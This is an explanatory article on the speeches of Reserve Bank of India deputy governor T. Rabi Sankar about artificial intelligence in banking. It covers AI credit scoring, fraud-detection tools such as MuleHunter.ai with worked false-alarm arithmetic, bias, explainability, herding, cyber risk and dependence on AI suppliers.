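# T. Rabi Sankar's speeches on artificial intelligence in banking and finance

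## Who T. Rabi Sankar is and where he spoke about AI

T. Rabi Sankar was a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, from May 2021 until he retired in spring 2026. His responsibilities included payment systems and information technology. On 7 October 2025 he gave a keynote on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance at the Global Fintech Fest, a yearly financial technology conference in Mumbai. It is his only known speech wholly about AI. His other recorded remarks on AI are short, and most are in speeches about payments, regulation and financial technology firms.

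The RBI issues the rupee, conducts monetary policy, manages the government's debt and the country's foreign exchange reserves, and regulates banks, other lenders and payment systems. Rabi Sankar (2022), in *Fintech & Regulation*, described the bank as both a developer and a regulator of the financial system. As a developer, it led the creation of the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the system Indians use to send money instantly between bank accounts. A governor heads the RBI, and the news agency ANI reported in *Swaminathan Janakiraman Re-appointed as RBI Deputy Governor for Two Years* (2026) that it has four deputy governors. The central government appoints the deputies for fixed terms, and each is responsible for a group of departments. Their speeches are a good guide to the RBI's views, but the RBI sets binding rules for banks through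 directions and circulars.

Rabi Sankar joined the RBI in 1990 and became known for his work on government debt. According to his biography at the Point Zero Forum, a conference on finance and technology, he played a key role in the rules for India's government securities market in the early 2000s and in setting up the RBI's anonymous screen-based system for trading those securities. He also helped to create a debt management unit inside the Ministry of Finance, advised the government of Bangladesh and worked as a consultant to the International Monetary Fund. He has a Master of Philosophy in economics from Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. Later, as an executive director, the rank below deputy governor, he oversaw payments, information technology, fintech and risk monitoring, according to BW Businessworld's *RBI extends Deputy Governor T Rabi Sankar's term by one year*. As deputy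 governor he was responsible for payments, information technology, public debt, reserves, currency and foreign exchange. This background shows in his speeches, where he tends to describe what a bank does before considering what a new technology could change about it.

Accounts of his retirement differ by a few days. His first term was for three years from May 2021. The government extended it by a year from 3 May 2024, and the RBI (2025) announced a second one-year extension from 3 May 2025. On those dates, his term ran to 2 May 2026. This is consistent with RBI's *Shri Rohit Jain appointed as Deputy Governor, Reserve Bank of India* (2026), dated 2 May, which appointed his successor, until then an executive director, for three years from the day he joined "on or after May 03, 2026". But IANS's *Rohit Jain named RBI deputy governor for three-year term*, also of 2 May, says Rabi Sankar retired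 "late last month", and Asianet Newsable's *Rohit Jain appointed as new RBI Deputy Governor, replacing T Rabi Sankar* (2026) also puts the retirement in April. His last working day was probably 30 April, since 1 May was a public holiday in Mumbai and 2 May was a Saturday, which may explain the difference. The official dates are better for the end of the term. Jain took charge on Monday 4 May, and his departments include fintech and risk monitoring.

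### How good the records are

Most of the speeches have an official text. The RBI posted the ones discussed here on its website within six days of delivery. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, reprints some of them. *Responsible digital innovation* (Rabi Sankar, 2021), his address to that year's Global Fintech Fest, is available from both the RBI and the BIS. The 2025 keynote is the best documented. The RBI lists it under the day he gave it, the BIS reprinted it on 13 October, and the RBI's monthly Bulletin printed the full text on 20 October as *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Rabi Sankar, 2025).

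There are also official texts of two 2023 speeches, *RBI & Fintech* (2023) and *FinTech Innovation and approach to regulation* (2023), and of an address he gave a month after the AI keynote, *Transformational Technologies and Banking* (2025). The Research and Information System for Developing Countries (RIS), a policy institute in New Delhi, published the earliest text in *FinTech* by Sankar, Arun and Yanamandra (2021). It is a talk he gave at an RIS webinar in April 2021, days before he became deputy governor of the RBI.

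Sankar's spoken remarks did not always match the texts the RBI or RIS published. RIS's press release on the webinar, *Concentration of a few Big Tech players in fintech-based retail payment* (2021), reports him saying that two apps handled about 70 per cent of UPI traffic and that this raised little antitrust concern, since the apps hardly charge for anything. The printed talk has only a general warning about concentration in retail payments. At the Moneycontrol India Startup Conclave in July 2023, he said that India had no fintech regulations yet and that any would come only after consultation with the industry. A trade press article, *Need to find balance between innovation and regulation in the Fintech sector*, reports these remarks, but the RBI's text does not include them. The differences look trivial for the 2025 keynote. ANI's account, which Editorji ran as *AI promises efficiency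 and inclusion but needs strong oversight* (2025), quotes him calling AI's abilities unimaginable "a few years back", where the official text has "a decade ago". The official texts are therefore reliable for his prepared argument, but they leave out some of what he said. They are also partly staff work, as he ends the 2022 speech by thanking three RBI officials for their inputs.

Press reports cover two events, one of which is relevant to AI. In a widely copied story, he urges banks to be more "nimble" about technology and says that AI and quantum computing call for a non-standard response. Outlook Business' *Banking Sector Must Be Nimble To Adapt To Tech Changes* carries the story without a date. Rediff's *RBI Deputy Governor on Banking Sector Adaptation to Tech* has the same text with its original dateline, from the Press Trust of India (PTI) in Mumbai on Friday 9 February. During his years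 as deputy governor, 9 February fell on a Friday only in 2024. A second PTI story, Daily Excelsior's *Banks should be mindful of legal, cyber risks emanating from AI*, identifies the event as the Indian Banks' Association's 19th Annual Banking Technology Conference. Neither story gives the whole address, so it is unclear how much of it concerned AI. The coverage may overrepresent the topic, because reporters choose quotable lines and remarks about AI were very quotable in early 2024.

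The other event was the Global Fintech Fest of 2024. Rediff's *Fintech Responsibility*, also from PTI, reports that on 29 August he told fintech firms to consider the country's interests and to earn trust by acting responsibly, since much of the sector works without a licence.

The available record of Rabi Sankar's speeches has gaps. Business Standard, a financial newspaper, hosts an undated video of another address, his *Keynote Address* to its BFSI Insight Summit, without a transcript. In the RBI's speech list as it stood on 11 February 2026, his latest entry is a talk on stablecoins (private digital tokens that track the value of a currency) from 12 December 2025. Another deputy governor, Swaminathan (2026), gave an RBI speech on AI in spring 2026, *AI in finance*. Rabi Sankar had retired by the next Global Fintech Fest, where Governor Sanjay Malhotra gave a keynote, *Shaping the Next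 Decade of Finance* (2026). No remarks on AI by Rabi Sankar from 2026, before or after his retirement, have been found.

### The speeches in order

| Date | Event | Subject | How much concerns AI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2021 | RIS webinar | What fintech can and cannot change in banking | One sentence | Text in Sankar and colleagues; press release from RIS |
| 28 September 2021 | Global Fintech Fest | Digital innovation and its regulation | One sentence, the same as in April | Official text, *Responsible digital innovation* |
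| 21 December 2022 | Business Standard Summit, Mumbai | Regulation of fintech | One mention, in a list | Official text, *Fintech & Regulation* |
| 7 July 2023 | Moneycontrol India Startup Conclave, Bengaluru | The RBI's approach to fintech | None | Official text, *RBI & Fintech*; press report |
| 5 September 2023 | Global Fintech Fest, Mumbai | Banks and fintech firms as rivals and partners | None | Official text, *FinTech Innovation and approach to regulation* |
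| 9 February 2024 | Indian Banks' Association technology conference, Mumbai | Banks and new technology | Several reported remarks; full extent unknown | Press only, Rediff and Daily Excelsior |
| 29 August 2024 | Global Fintech Fest, Mumbai | Conduct of fintech firms | Not the reported theme | Press report, Rediff |
| 7 October 2025 | Global Fintech Fest, Mumbai | Responsible AI in finance | All of it | Official text, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*; press report |
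| 7 November 2025 | State Bank of India conclave, Mumbai | New technology as a challenge to banks | Three mentions, among other technologies | Official text, *Transformational Technologies and Banking* |
| 12 December 2025 | Mint BFSI Conclave, Mumbai | Stablecoins | Not the subject | Official text, in the RBI's list |

Until 2024, Sankar mentioned AI only in passing. A sentence he used twice in 2021 lists investment advice, fraud detection and help desks as areas where firms already used AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following programmed rules). In the April talk he also said that technology "cannot replace subjective human judgement", but he was talking about technology in general, so it would be a stretch to read this as an early view of AI. In December 2022 he listed AI, cloud computing and big data among the reasons fintech would dominate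 the delivery of financial services. His two speeches of 2023 do not mention AI, though ChatGPT had been out for months. The closest they come is algorithmic trading, which he grouped with cash machines as an older innovation.

He is first known to have treated AI as a problem of its own at the February 2024 conference, where he spoke about laws that would need redefining, data protection rules that banks might breach, and retraining staff. In November 2025, a month after his keynote on AI, he again listed it among other technologies, this time with quantum computing, blockchain and digital currencies, and did not present it as the greatest threat to banks. The two dangers to banks that he discussed at length were that digital currencies could give the economy money that banks did not create, and that blockchain could confirm payments without a bank.

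Another RBI deputy governor, M. Rajeshwar Rao, also gave a speech on AI in Indian finance, three weeks before Sankar's keynote, according to the RBI's list of speeches. Press coverage often attributes such remarks to "the RBI deputy governor", a title that four people can hold at once.

### Terms

Fintech firms use new technology to deliver financial services, and bigtech means very large technology companies that enter finance. Rabi Sankar also uses "fintech" for the technology itself. He and the Indian government use "digital public infrastructure" to mean shared systems that private firms may build on, such as UPI and the identity scheme Aadhaar. A mule account is a bank account that criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on.

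A lender usually judges applicants by their record of past loans. Alternative data are other records, such as payments and utility bills, which let a lender assess people who have never borrowed. A model is a program that turns such data into a score or a decision, and model risk is the chance of loss or harm because the model is wrong or people use it wrongly. Explainability is how well people can find out why a model reached a decision, and a model that lacks it is called a black box.

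Two more terms concern the financial system as a whole. Herding happens when many firms make the same trades or decisions at once, for instance because their models are alike. Concentration risk arises when many institutions depend on a few providers, so that one failure can hit them all. Rabi Sankar raised concentration at the 2021 Global Fintech Fest, but he was referring to dominant technology and infrastructure firms, not AI suppliers.

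The RBI set up the FREE-AI Committee to propose a framework for responsible and ethical AI in finance. The committee calls its guiding principles sutras, after the Sanskrit word for short sayings that condense a teaching.

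## The benefits he sees for credit, inclusion and efficiency

In the 2025 keynote, Sankar covered the benefits of AI in four short paragraphs. He expected it to widen access to finance, strengthen safeguards and cut costs. He named about a dozen uses but gave no figures and said little about how each would work. His colleague Rajeshwar Rao had gone into more detail in *Balancing Innovation and Prudence* (2025), which described what AI could do at each stage of a loan.

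### A borrower without a credit history

Sankar's first example was using alternative data to score the credit of "unbanked customers". The term is imprecise, because a person with no bank account leaves few transactions to analyse. The people with most to gain have an account but have never had a loan. According to Rao, India has largely reached its goal of a bank account for every adult, but only around 25 per cent of adults have access to credit from formal institutions.

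Suppose a vegetable seller who accepts UPI payments wants to borrow 20,000 rupees for a better cart. She has no record of past loans, so the lender can't judge her by an ordinary credit score and will probably refuse her or ask for collateral. A lender that uses alternative data would ask for her consent to collect, say, a year of UPI receipts, her electricity bills and any subsidies she receives. The Grameen Credit Score, a government initiative that Rao cited, draws on the same kinds of record. Software turns her records into measures such as how much her weekly takings vary, how often her balance runs close to zero and how many bills she paid late. A model compares these with the same measures for past borrowers, whose repayment the lender already knows, and estimates the chance that she will default.

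Suppose the lender assumes a 12 per cent chance of default for anyone it knows nothing about, and lends only to people whose chance is below 8 per cent. The model estimates the vegetable seller's chance at 5 per cent, so she gets the loan. If a default would cost the lender the whole sum, its expected loss on her falls from 2,400 rupees to 1,000, and it can charge her less. If her takings had been erratic, the estimate might have been 15 per cent, and the lender would have refused her with more confidence than before. Alternative data therefore help some people and hurt others, because they separate applicants who used to look alike. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely she resembles the past borrowers, and the data can be biased and expose private habits.

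The lender also needs a way to get the records. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, the RBI's subsidiary for new technology, runs the Unified Lending Interface, which gives lenders digital access to borrowers' data from many sources, including land records. By 31 March 2026 it had 117 lenders and 134 data services, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. Informist's *Fintechs exposing Achilles' heel of Indian banking system* (2025) reports Sankar saying in November 2025 that India had to start extending digital public infrastructure to lending, though the remark does not appear in the official text.

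### Language, advice and paperwork

Language interfaces would help people who have an account but find banking hard to use. A voice assistant converts a spoken question into text, works out what the customer wants and answers in the same language. Rao expected such tools to reach people who speak different languages and have different levels of literacy. Sankar also wanted chatbots to provide support at all hours.

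Sankar said that robo-advisors, programs that give automated investment advice, make advice affordable to small investors. Customers answer questions about their goals and how much loss they could bear, and the program proposes a mix of investments. Serving one more customer costs almost nothing. To use invented fees, a human adviser who charges 5,000 rupees a year takes a tenth of a 50,000-rupee portfolio, while a program that charges half a per cent takes 250 rupees. The lower fee does not guarantee that the advice is good.

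He expected banks themselves to make large savings in back-office work, loan processing and identity checks. Software can pull names, dates and amounts out of invoices and contracts, so staff no longer copy them by hand. Rao added that it can read handwriting and look for signs of forgery. A small firm that needs cash to buy stock might then get a loan decision soon enough for the money to be useful.

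AI can also spot unusual activity, which fraud detection and compliance monitoring depend on. A model learns how an account normally behaves and raises an alert when, for example, a pensioner who usually makes small payments suddenly sends their whole balance to a stranger at night. It has to work in real time because UPI payments are instant. In compliance work, staff review the alert and decide whether the transaction is suspicious enough to report.

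Sankar also said that firms already use AI in trading to find short-term gaps in prices. Of the uses he listed, this is the least relevant to inclusion, because the profit from a brief mispricing goes to whoever trades first.

### MuleHunter.ai

The keynote's one concrete example is MuleHunter.ai, an Innovation Hub tool that looks for mule accounts. Sankar said about 20 commercial banks were using it. He claimed it had "greater accuracy and precision with significantly low false positive rates" than the banks' rule-based systems, but he gave no figures.

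A rule-based system might flag any account that receives money from many strangers and passes most of it on within a day. That describes a mule account, but also the account of a vegetable seller who collects from customers and pays a wholesaler every morning. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub says that fixed rules like this produce many false alarms and take longer, so many mule accounts go undetected. Its model uses many features of an account's behaviour to estimate the probability that the account is a mule. The bank that holds the account then makes its own checks and decides what to do.

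The number of banks with the tool rose from five in mid-2025, according to Moneycontrol, to 23 by 10 December, according to MediaNama (2025), which got its figure from the RBI through a right-to-information request. The RBI's annual report gives 26 at the end of March 2026. The latest count, 29, comes from a finance ministry answer to parliament on 28 July, reprinted in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

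There is much less evidence on how well the tool works. An RBI official, Suvendu Pati, said Canara Bank had reached 95 per cent accuracy in detecting mule accounts, according to Moneycontrol. The RBI does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate. It also declined to tell MediaNama how many mule accounts the tool had found, saying that it holds the data in trust for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests.

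The missing false-alarm rate is the share of honest accounts that the tool flags by mistake. It matters because mule accounts are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank has a million accounts, 1,000 of which are mules, and the tool catches 900 of the mules.

| False-alarm rate (invented) | Honest accounts flagged | Mule accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are mules |
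|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 900 | 90% |

If *p* is the share of accounts that are mules, *d* the share of mules the tool catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* applies to nearly every customer. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, investigators would clear about eleven honest customers for every mule they found.

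The Canara Bank figure could mean several things. If the tool classifies 95 per cent of all accounts correctly, that is a poor result, because a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9 per cent of the accounts in this example. If it catches 95 per cent of mules and clears 95 per cent of honest customers, about one flag in 54 is correct. If 95 per cent of the flagged accounts turned out to be mules, the result is excellent.

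According to ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026), the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, has identified about 2.7 million mule accounts. India has roughly a billion adults, most with at least one account, so these are well under 1 per cent of accounts.

A false fraud alert may soon disrupt a customer's life more than a phone call from the bank does. On 27 November 2026 the RBI finalised a procedure for temporary debit holds on money or accounts linked to suspected fraud, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). The procedure takes effect on 1 July 2027. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports that the September draft let banks hold the money immediately and gave customers 20 days to explain the transactions. If a hold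 stops a vegetable seller from paying her wholesaler for a few days, she has no stock to sell.

### The payments intelligence platform

The Digital Payments Intelligence Platform would score each payment as it happens, whereas MuleHunter.ai scores accounts. In October 2025, Sankar said only that work was under way to explore the platform. Its first phase is a shared registry built from suspicious and fraudulent transactions that banks report, and its second is an AI model that rates the risk of each transaction.

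The registry has been running since August 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment and Settlement Systems and Information Technology* (2026), another chapter of the annual report, and the RBI expects to complete the AI phase by March 2027. K. Satyanarayana Raju, who heads the new corporation that will operate the platform, told Saha (2026) in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* that testing of the second phase was over and that the corporation was acquiring the technology. Banks would set their own risk tolerance. A low-risk payment could go through at once, a medium-risk one after a delay, and a high-risk one might bring further checks. In September 2026 an RBI deputy governor, Shirish Chandra Murmu, said the corporation was running a pilot with eight banks (IANS, *IDPIC running on pilot basis in 8 banks to boost cyber resilience*, 2026).

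False alarms will matter even more here. The Reserve Bank of India counted about 242 billion UPI transactions in the year to March 2026, or some 660 million a day. If the platform scored all of them and delayed one in every thousand legitimate payments, it would hold up about 660,000 a day.

### How far lenders use AI

Sankar said in the keynote that AI was already reshaping finance around the world and that India had been a notable participant. Surveys for the RBI's FREE-AI Committee, which reported two months earlier, suggest more modest adoption. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, 20.8 per cent of the institutions surveyed were deploying AI, while 67 per cent wanted to explore it. The exam-preparation site Adda247 gives the same share, as 127 of 612 institutions, but includes those still developing AI as well as those using it, so actual use may have been lower. On Adda247's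 count, the share was 27 per cent among non-bank lenders and zero among the smallest urban co-operative banks.

Rao, however, said that more than three-quarters of banks in RBI surveys from 2023 and 2024 had AI chatbots. Both findings can be true if those surveys covered mainly larger banks, since the committee's sample included many small lenders. In August 2026 Governor Malhotra told a banking conference that many of the banks attending were already deploying AI, according to IANS (2026).

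Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) reports that Indian banks' use of AI drops off sharply for whole workflows and for decisions with serious consequences. Lending to someone with no credit history is such a decision, so the benefit Sankar put first is probably among the furthest from wide use. He allowed for this delay, expecting AI to "begin to play a substantial role" in credit decisions and inclusion only in the medium term, after a first period of training and awareness.

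### What technology can and cannot change

In his 2021 speech to the Global Fintech Fest, Sankar described the limits of financial technology. He argued that banks bridge two gaps between savers and borrowers. The first is in space, because the two do not know each other or live in different places. The second is in time, as when a saver has money now and a borrower needs it in a month. Technology can close the first gap by finding and matching people, but closing the second requires someone to take the deposit today, lend it later and have cash ready if the saver wants it back. Banks can do this because they create money and credit. Sankar said that a fintech firm that did the same would be acting as a bank and should face the same rules.

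AI credit scoring fits this argument well, although he did not make the connection. A better score helps a lender find the vegetable seller and assess her credit risk, but it does not provide the 20,000 rupees.

By November 2025 he was less sure that banks' position was safe. UPI moves money between bank accounts, but people associate it with apps run by non-banks. Sankar said the app firms had newer systems, data from across many banks, and lower costs, partly because they avoided much of the regulatory burden. He conceded this was arguably unfair to banks. But he thought banks had failed to see UPI's potential, probably because licensing protects them from competition and so reduces their drive to innovate.

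He feared that they could lose ground again. He called digital currencies and blockchain fundamental threats, and both undercut his 2021 argument. His only specific point about AI was that it can interpret blockchain data. He also called the risks from all these technologies "more conceptual than actual" at that stage.

His advice to banks was about new technology in general. He said they should replace rigid core systems, the software that holds their accounts, with more flexible ones, because adding digital services to old systems bit by bit was unlikely to keep them competitive. They should also build digital and data skills at every level and reward staff for learning, a change of culture he thought was perhaps the most important step. He advised them to open their systems to fintech firms and treat those firms as partners, without relaxing their own financial discipline. He had recommended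 partnership in 2021 too, but said then that a bank's real competitors were other banks that made better use of fintech. In 2025 he spoke of banks having to compete with the fintech firms themselves.

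## The risks he names, for customers and for the financial system

Sankar spent four paragraphs of his 2025 keynote on the risks of AI, as many as he spent on the benefits. The risks he named were bias, unexplained decisions, dangers to markets and job losses. He described what could go wrong but gave no examples of it happening. He thought finance had less margin for error than other fields because financial institutions depend on trust. He did not list cyberattacks or dependence on a few suppliers among the risks, though he had warned of both in earlier speeches about other technology.

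### Bias

A credit model learns from past lending, so it can learn the prejudices of past lenders. If loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one part of a city, the data will include few repaid loans from there, and the model may treat the whole area as risky. Deleting caste, religion or sex from the data doesn't solve this, because an address or occupation can reveal much the same information. Sankar said such systems were likely to "perpetuate or amplify historical discrimination" in credit and in hiring.

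He also said that even small biases in the data could systematically exclude groups of people from financial services. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have the same real chances of default, spread evenly between 2 and 12 per cent, and a lender accepts anyone below 8 per cent. It should accept 600 people from each group. If biased data makes the lender's model overstate the second group's chances by one percentage point, the lender will accept only the 500 people in that group whose real chance is below 7 per cent, and will reject 100 who should have qualified.

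This is far from shutting out the whole group, but the error is hard to escape. Human loan officers have prejudices too, but different ones, so someone refused at one bank can try another. If every lender buys the same score, they all refuse the same 100 people. The lenders also never find out that these people would have repaid, so the next model learns from the same distorted records.

### Refusals without reasons

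Suppose a lender refuses a loan to the vegetable seller who wants a better cart. If the lender used a simple scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each fact, it can tell her that it refused because she paid three electricity bills late. A black-box model may combine hundreds of measures in ways that even its developers can't trace. The lender then knows only that her score was too low, so she can't correct a mistake in her records or work out what to change.

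Sankar said this opacity makes it hard for regulators and auditors to understand decisions, which undermines accountability. It also makes bias harder to find, but an auditor can still look for it without inspecting the model by comparing refusal rates between groups, provided the lender records each applicant's group.

He added that regulators and lenders usually have to give reasons when they take action or deny a service, so a lack of explainability may "constrain the use of such tools". This could limit adoption as well as harm customers. The RBI faces the same constraint, since it would struggle to justify penalising a bank only because a model had flagged it.

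### Behavioural data and the new privacy law

Sankar devoted one sentence of the keynote to the use of behavioural data for "manipulative cross-selling or risk profiling". Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. An app might detect that the vegetable seller's balance runs low just before school fees are due, and offer her an expensive loan that week. The same data could support a fair offer, so the abuse is hard to define in a rule.

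Sankar called this an ethical issue. In his 2021 speech to the Global Fintech Fest, he had treated privacy and the monetisation of data as legal problems too, and said countries had "legislative and regulatory deficits" in dealing with them. Those remarks were about fintech and bigtech, not AI.

He warned about the legal risks of AI at the bankers' conference in February 2024. Rediff Money's *RBI Warns Banks on AI Risks* (2024) quotes him saying that the adoption of AI meant "laws are to be redefined", that rules under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act would come soon, and that "banks may be in violation of some of it". The report does not specify which rules he meant. Consent is one likely problem, because the Act, which parliament passed in August 2023, generally ties consent to a stated purpose. A bank that collected records to make payments may therefore not be free to train a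 model on them.

The rules came later than he expected. The government issued them in November 2025, a month after the keynote, and gave organisations 18 months to meet most of the duties. The main duties will therefore apply to banks from May 2027, more than three years after he told them to start preparing.

### Who answers for a mistake

A bank may buy a lending model from a supplier that built it on another company's software and trained it on a third company's data. If the model wrongly refuses loans to thousands of people, the bank can blame the supplier, and the supplier can reply that the bank used the model on customers it was never meant for. Sankar said it becomes "difficult to assign responsibility" when an AI makes a harmful decision, and that this makes the other dangers worse. He also expected that the law would always struggle to keep up with technology, and had said much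 the same of fintech in 2021.

The RBI has since answered part of the question. Its guidance of 3 December 2026 keeps lenders accountable for the outcomes of the models they use, including models from outside providers, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Lenders should also arrange independent validation, even if the provider has certified the model. The lender therefore answers to the RBI, but it can still dispute with its supplier who bears the loss.

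In the keynote, Sankar spoke of "AI misjudgments" and "over-reliance on automation". Together these cover most of what is meant by "model risk", the subject of the new guidance, though he did not use that term. A model trained on years with few defaults, for example, will probably underestimate losses in a recession. Over-reliance is a fault in the model's users, such as an employee who has seen it get 200 cases right and may approve the next one without reading it. Sankar feared that institutions would lose oversight or step in too late. The guidance likewise directs institutions to address excessive reliance on automated results and decision fatigue.

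### Models that sell together

Sankar's main example of a risk to the whole system was herding. He said that wide use of AI-driven trading models could "amplify volatility".

Suppose ten funds hold the same share, which trades at 100 rupees. Each fund's model sells its whole holding once the price falls to a set level, and each sale lowers the price by one rupee. Bad news then cuts the price to 98.

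| Prices at which the ten models sell | Funds that sell | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All at 98 | 10 | 88 |
| 98, 97, 96 and so on, down to 89 | 10 | 88 |
| 98, 95, 92 and so on, down to 71 | 1 | 97 |

If the models are all alike, a fall of 2 rupees becomes a fall of 12. The second row is more worrying because the result is the same even though the models differ. Each sale takes the price down to the next fund's limit, which sets off another sale. The selling stops only when the limits are far enough apart.

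Ordinary automatic sell orders can cause this without AI. AI could make it more likely if firms train their models on the same market data or buy them from the same supplier. The example also assumes that nobody buys as the price falls. In a real market, investors would buy the share at 92 rupees if they still thought it was worth 98, but not if their models had given them the same low estimate as the sellers. How bad herding gets therefore depends on how alike the buyers are, as well as the sellers, and Sankar offered no evidence about how alike either group is in India.

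He also said that AI misjudgments "can trigger market dislocations". In the example, the first fall could come from a model misreading a headline rather than from real bad news.

He did not discuss how investors' enthusiasm for AI affects markets. In June 2026 the RBI flagged AI-led stock market gains as a source of financial fragility, according to Outlook Business.

### Cyberattacks

Sankar's warnings about cyberattacks came before the keynote, and little in them is specific to AI. In September 2021 he said cybersecurity risks were "likely to overshadow financial risks for all". That paragraph of the speech ends with a reference to a BIS paper, so the judgement may not have been originally his. He also cited TransUnion, a credit reporting company, which found that suspected online fraud attempts from India against financial firms rose by 89 per cent between the last four months of 2020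 and the first four of 2021.

At the February 2024 conference he told bankers to focus on cyber risk. Outlook Business paraphrases him as saying that every system can be breached at some level, which is why everyone is preparing to recover from an attack. Rediff Money attributes the cyber risks to AI, but he doesn't make that link in any of the remarks it quotes.

The link became much clearer in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find flaws in software. Anthropic at first limited access to selected organisations and to defensive uses, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a column by Lalitagauri Kulkarni. Such a model can help both banks and criminals. A bank can use it to find flaws first, but then has to write a fix, test it and install it without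 interrupting payments, while a criminal needs only one flaw that the bank has not yet fixed.

By 22 April the RBI was discussing Mythos with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, according to unnamed sources in Asia Insurance Post's *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026). The sources also said the National Payments Corporation of India wanted early access to look for weaknesses, but might not get it because the model ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States.

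The RBI's Department of Supervision then sent an advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. According to the consultancy KPMG's summary, *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), it covers both attacks that use AI and the institutions' own AI systems. Among other things, it calls for them to:

- fix flaws in critical and exposed systems faster, and keep an up-to-date list of software components
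- prepare staff for deepfakes, meaning faked voices or video of real people
- design systems on the assumption that an attacker will get in
- give AI agents only the access they need, with approval steps and full logs of what they do.

The assumption that attackers will get in resembles Sankar's 2024 remark, but it is a common principle in computer security. No source credits him with the advisory. He was in his last days in office when the first version came out, and his colleague Swaminathan spoke for the RBI on Mythos in June. Swaminathan said the RBI was fully prepared for both conventional and AI-related threats, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*.

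That month, the RBI nevertheless told the institutions it regulates to assess the gaps in their AI preparedness, get their boards' approval and draw up action plans with deadlines, Outlook Business reported. AI-enabled attacks ranked as the most important near-term cyber threat in an RBI survey published on 30 June. The survey also found robust practices for testing critical systems for weaknesses.

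On 4 November, Ranjan (2026) reported in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* that the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre had warned that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial systems, take money and erase the evidence. Later that month, Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reported that closer RBI scrutiny was pushing financial firms to hire security chiefs while skilled people were scarce.

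### Dependence on a few suppliers

Sankar said nothing in the 2025 keynote about banks depending on a few AI providers. This is surprising because the RBI's June 2025 stability report had raised over-reliance on a few major IT and cloud providers, according to Deccan Herald. Das (2024), then RBI governor, had also warned in *Central banking at crossroads* in October 2024 that heavy reliance on AI could create concentration risk, especially if a few providers dominated the market, and that their failures "may cascade across the entire financial sector".

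Sankar's own warnings date from 2021 and concern payments and bigtech. According to RIS, he said at the April webinar that competition could weaken if retail payments were concentrated in two or three outside firms. But he played down the danger for UPI, saying that the two leading apps were "just the front-end" and had no control over UPI itself. He was also reluctant to limit their market share, because this could slow the spread of digital payments.

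In September 2021 Sankar said regulators had to deal with "single-point-of-failure risks arising from market concentration" and watch for new points of failure as non-financial firms took over parts of a financial service. He had "no clear answer" on what to do, because limits on market share might let in rivals but also discourage innovators.

The warning about single points of failure applies well to AI suppliers. If 30 banks screen payments with the same company's model, an outage leaves all 30 without it, and a mistake in the model recurs at every bank. The trade-off over market share applies too, since limiting how many banks could use the best model would push some to a worse one.

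His reasons for not worrying much about the UPI apps do not apply to AI suppliers. When a payment app fails, customers can open another one and reach the same bank account through the same system. A bank that loses its fraud model has to connect, test and validate a replacement, which could take months. Losing a chatbot supplier is more like losing a payment app, since customers can still phone the bank. He was also reassured that the apps charged for hardly anything, but AI companies do charge, and a dominant one could raise its prices. Finally, the National Payments Corporation had a plan for a more even split between the apps, but no Indian body has similar power over a foreign AI company.

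In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to them. Less than two weeks later, more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions had access again. Kulkarni described the episode in Business Standard and named no Indian bank that lost a service. But a bank that had built its fraud checks on either model would have lost those checks because of a foreign government's decision. Sankar did not discuss this kind of failure in 2021. Banks can protect themselves by keeping a second supplier ready or by running a downloadable model on their own machines, though both cost money.

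The RBI's *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), a chapter of its June stability report, lists dependence on a small number of service providers among the risks from the most advanced AI models. The report also found that banks rely heavily on outside vendors for cybersecurity, according to Outlook Money. Some of the firms that protect banks from AI-enabled attacks could therefore be a shared weak point.

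### Jobs and superintelligence

According to Rediff Money, Sankar said in February 2024 that every new technology had erased a few jobs but created new ones, and that workers would need new skills.

By the 2025 keynote Sankar was less sure. He said the long-run effect would depend on whether AI was like the Industrial Revolution and electricity or "a fundamentally different kind of change". For the second view he cited Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Tegmark argues that earlier technologies amplified human ability, while AI is the first to create intelligence itself. If that is right, retraining may not help for long. Workers who lost jobs to earlier machines could move to tasks the machines couldn't do, but AI might learn those tasks too.

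Sankar did not choose between the two views or forecast what would happen to bank jobs. But the savings he expected banks to make would presumably come largely from employing fewer people.

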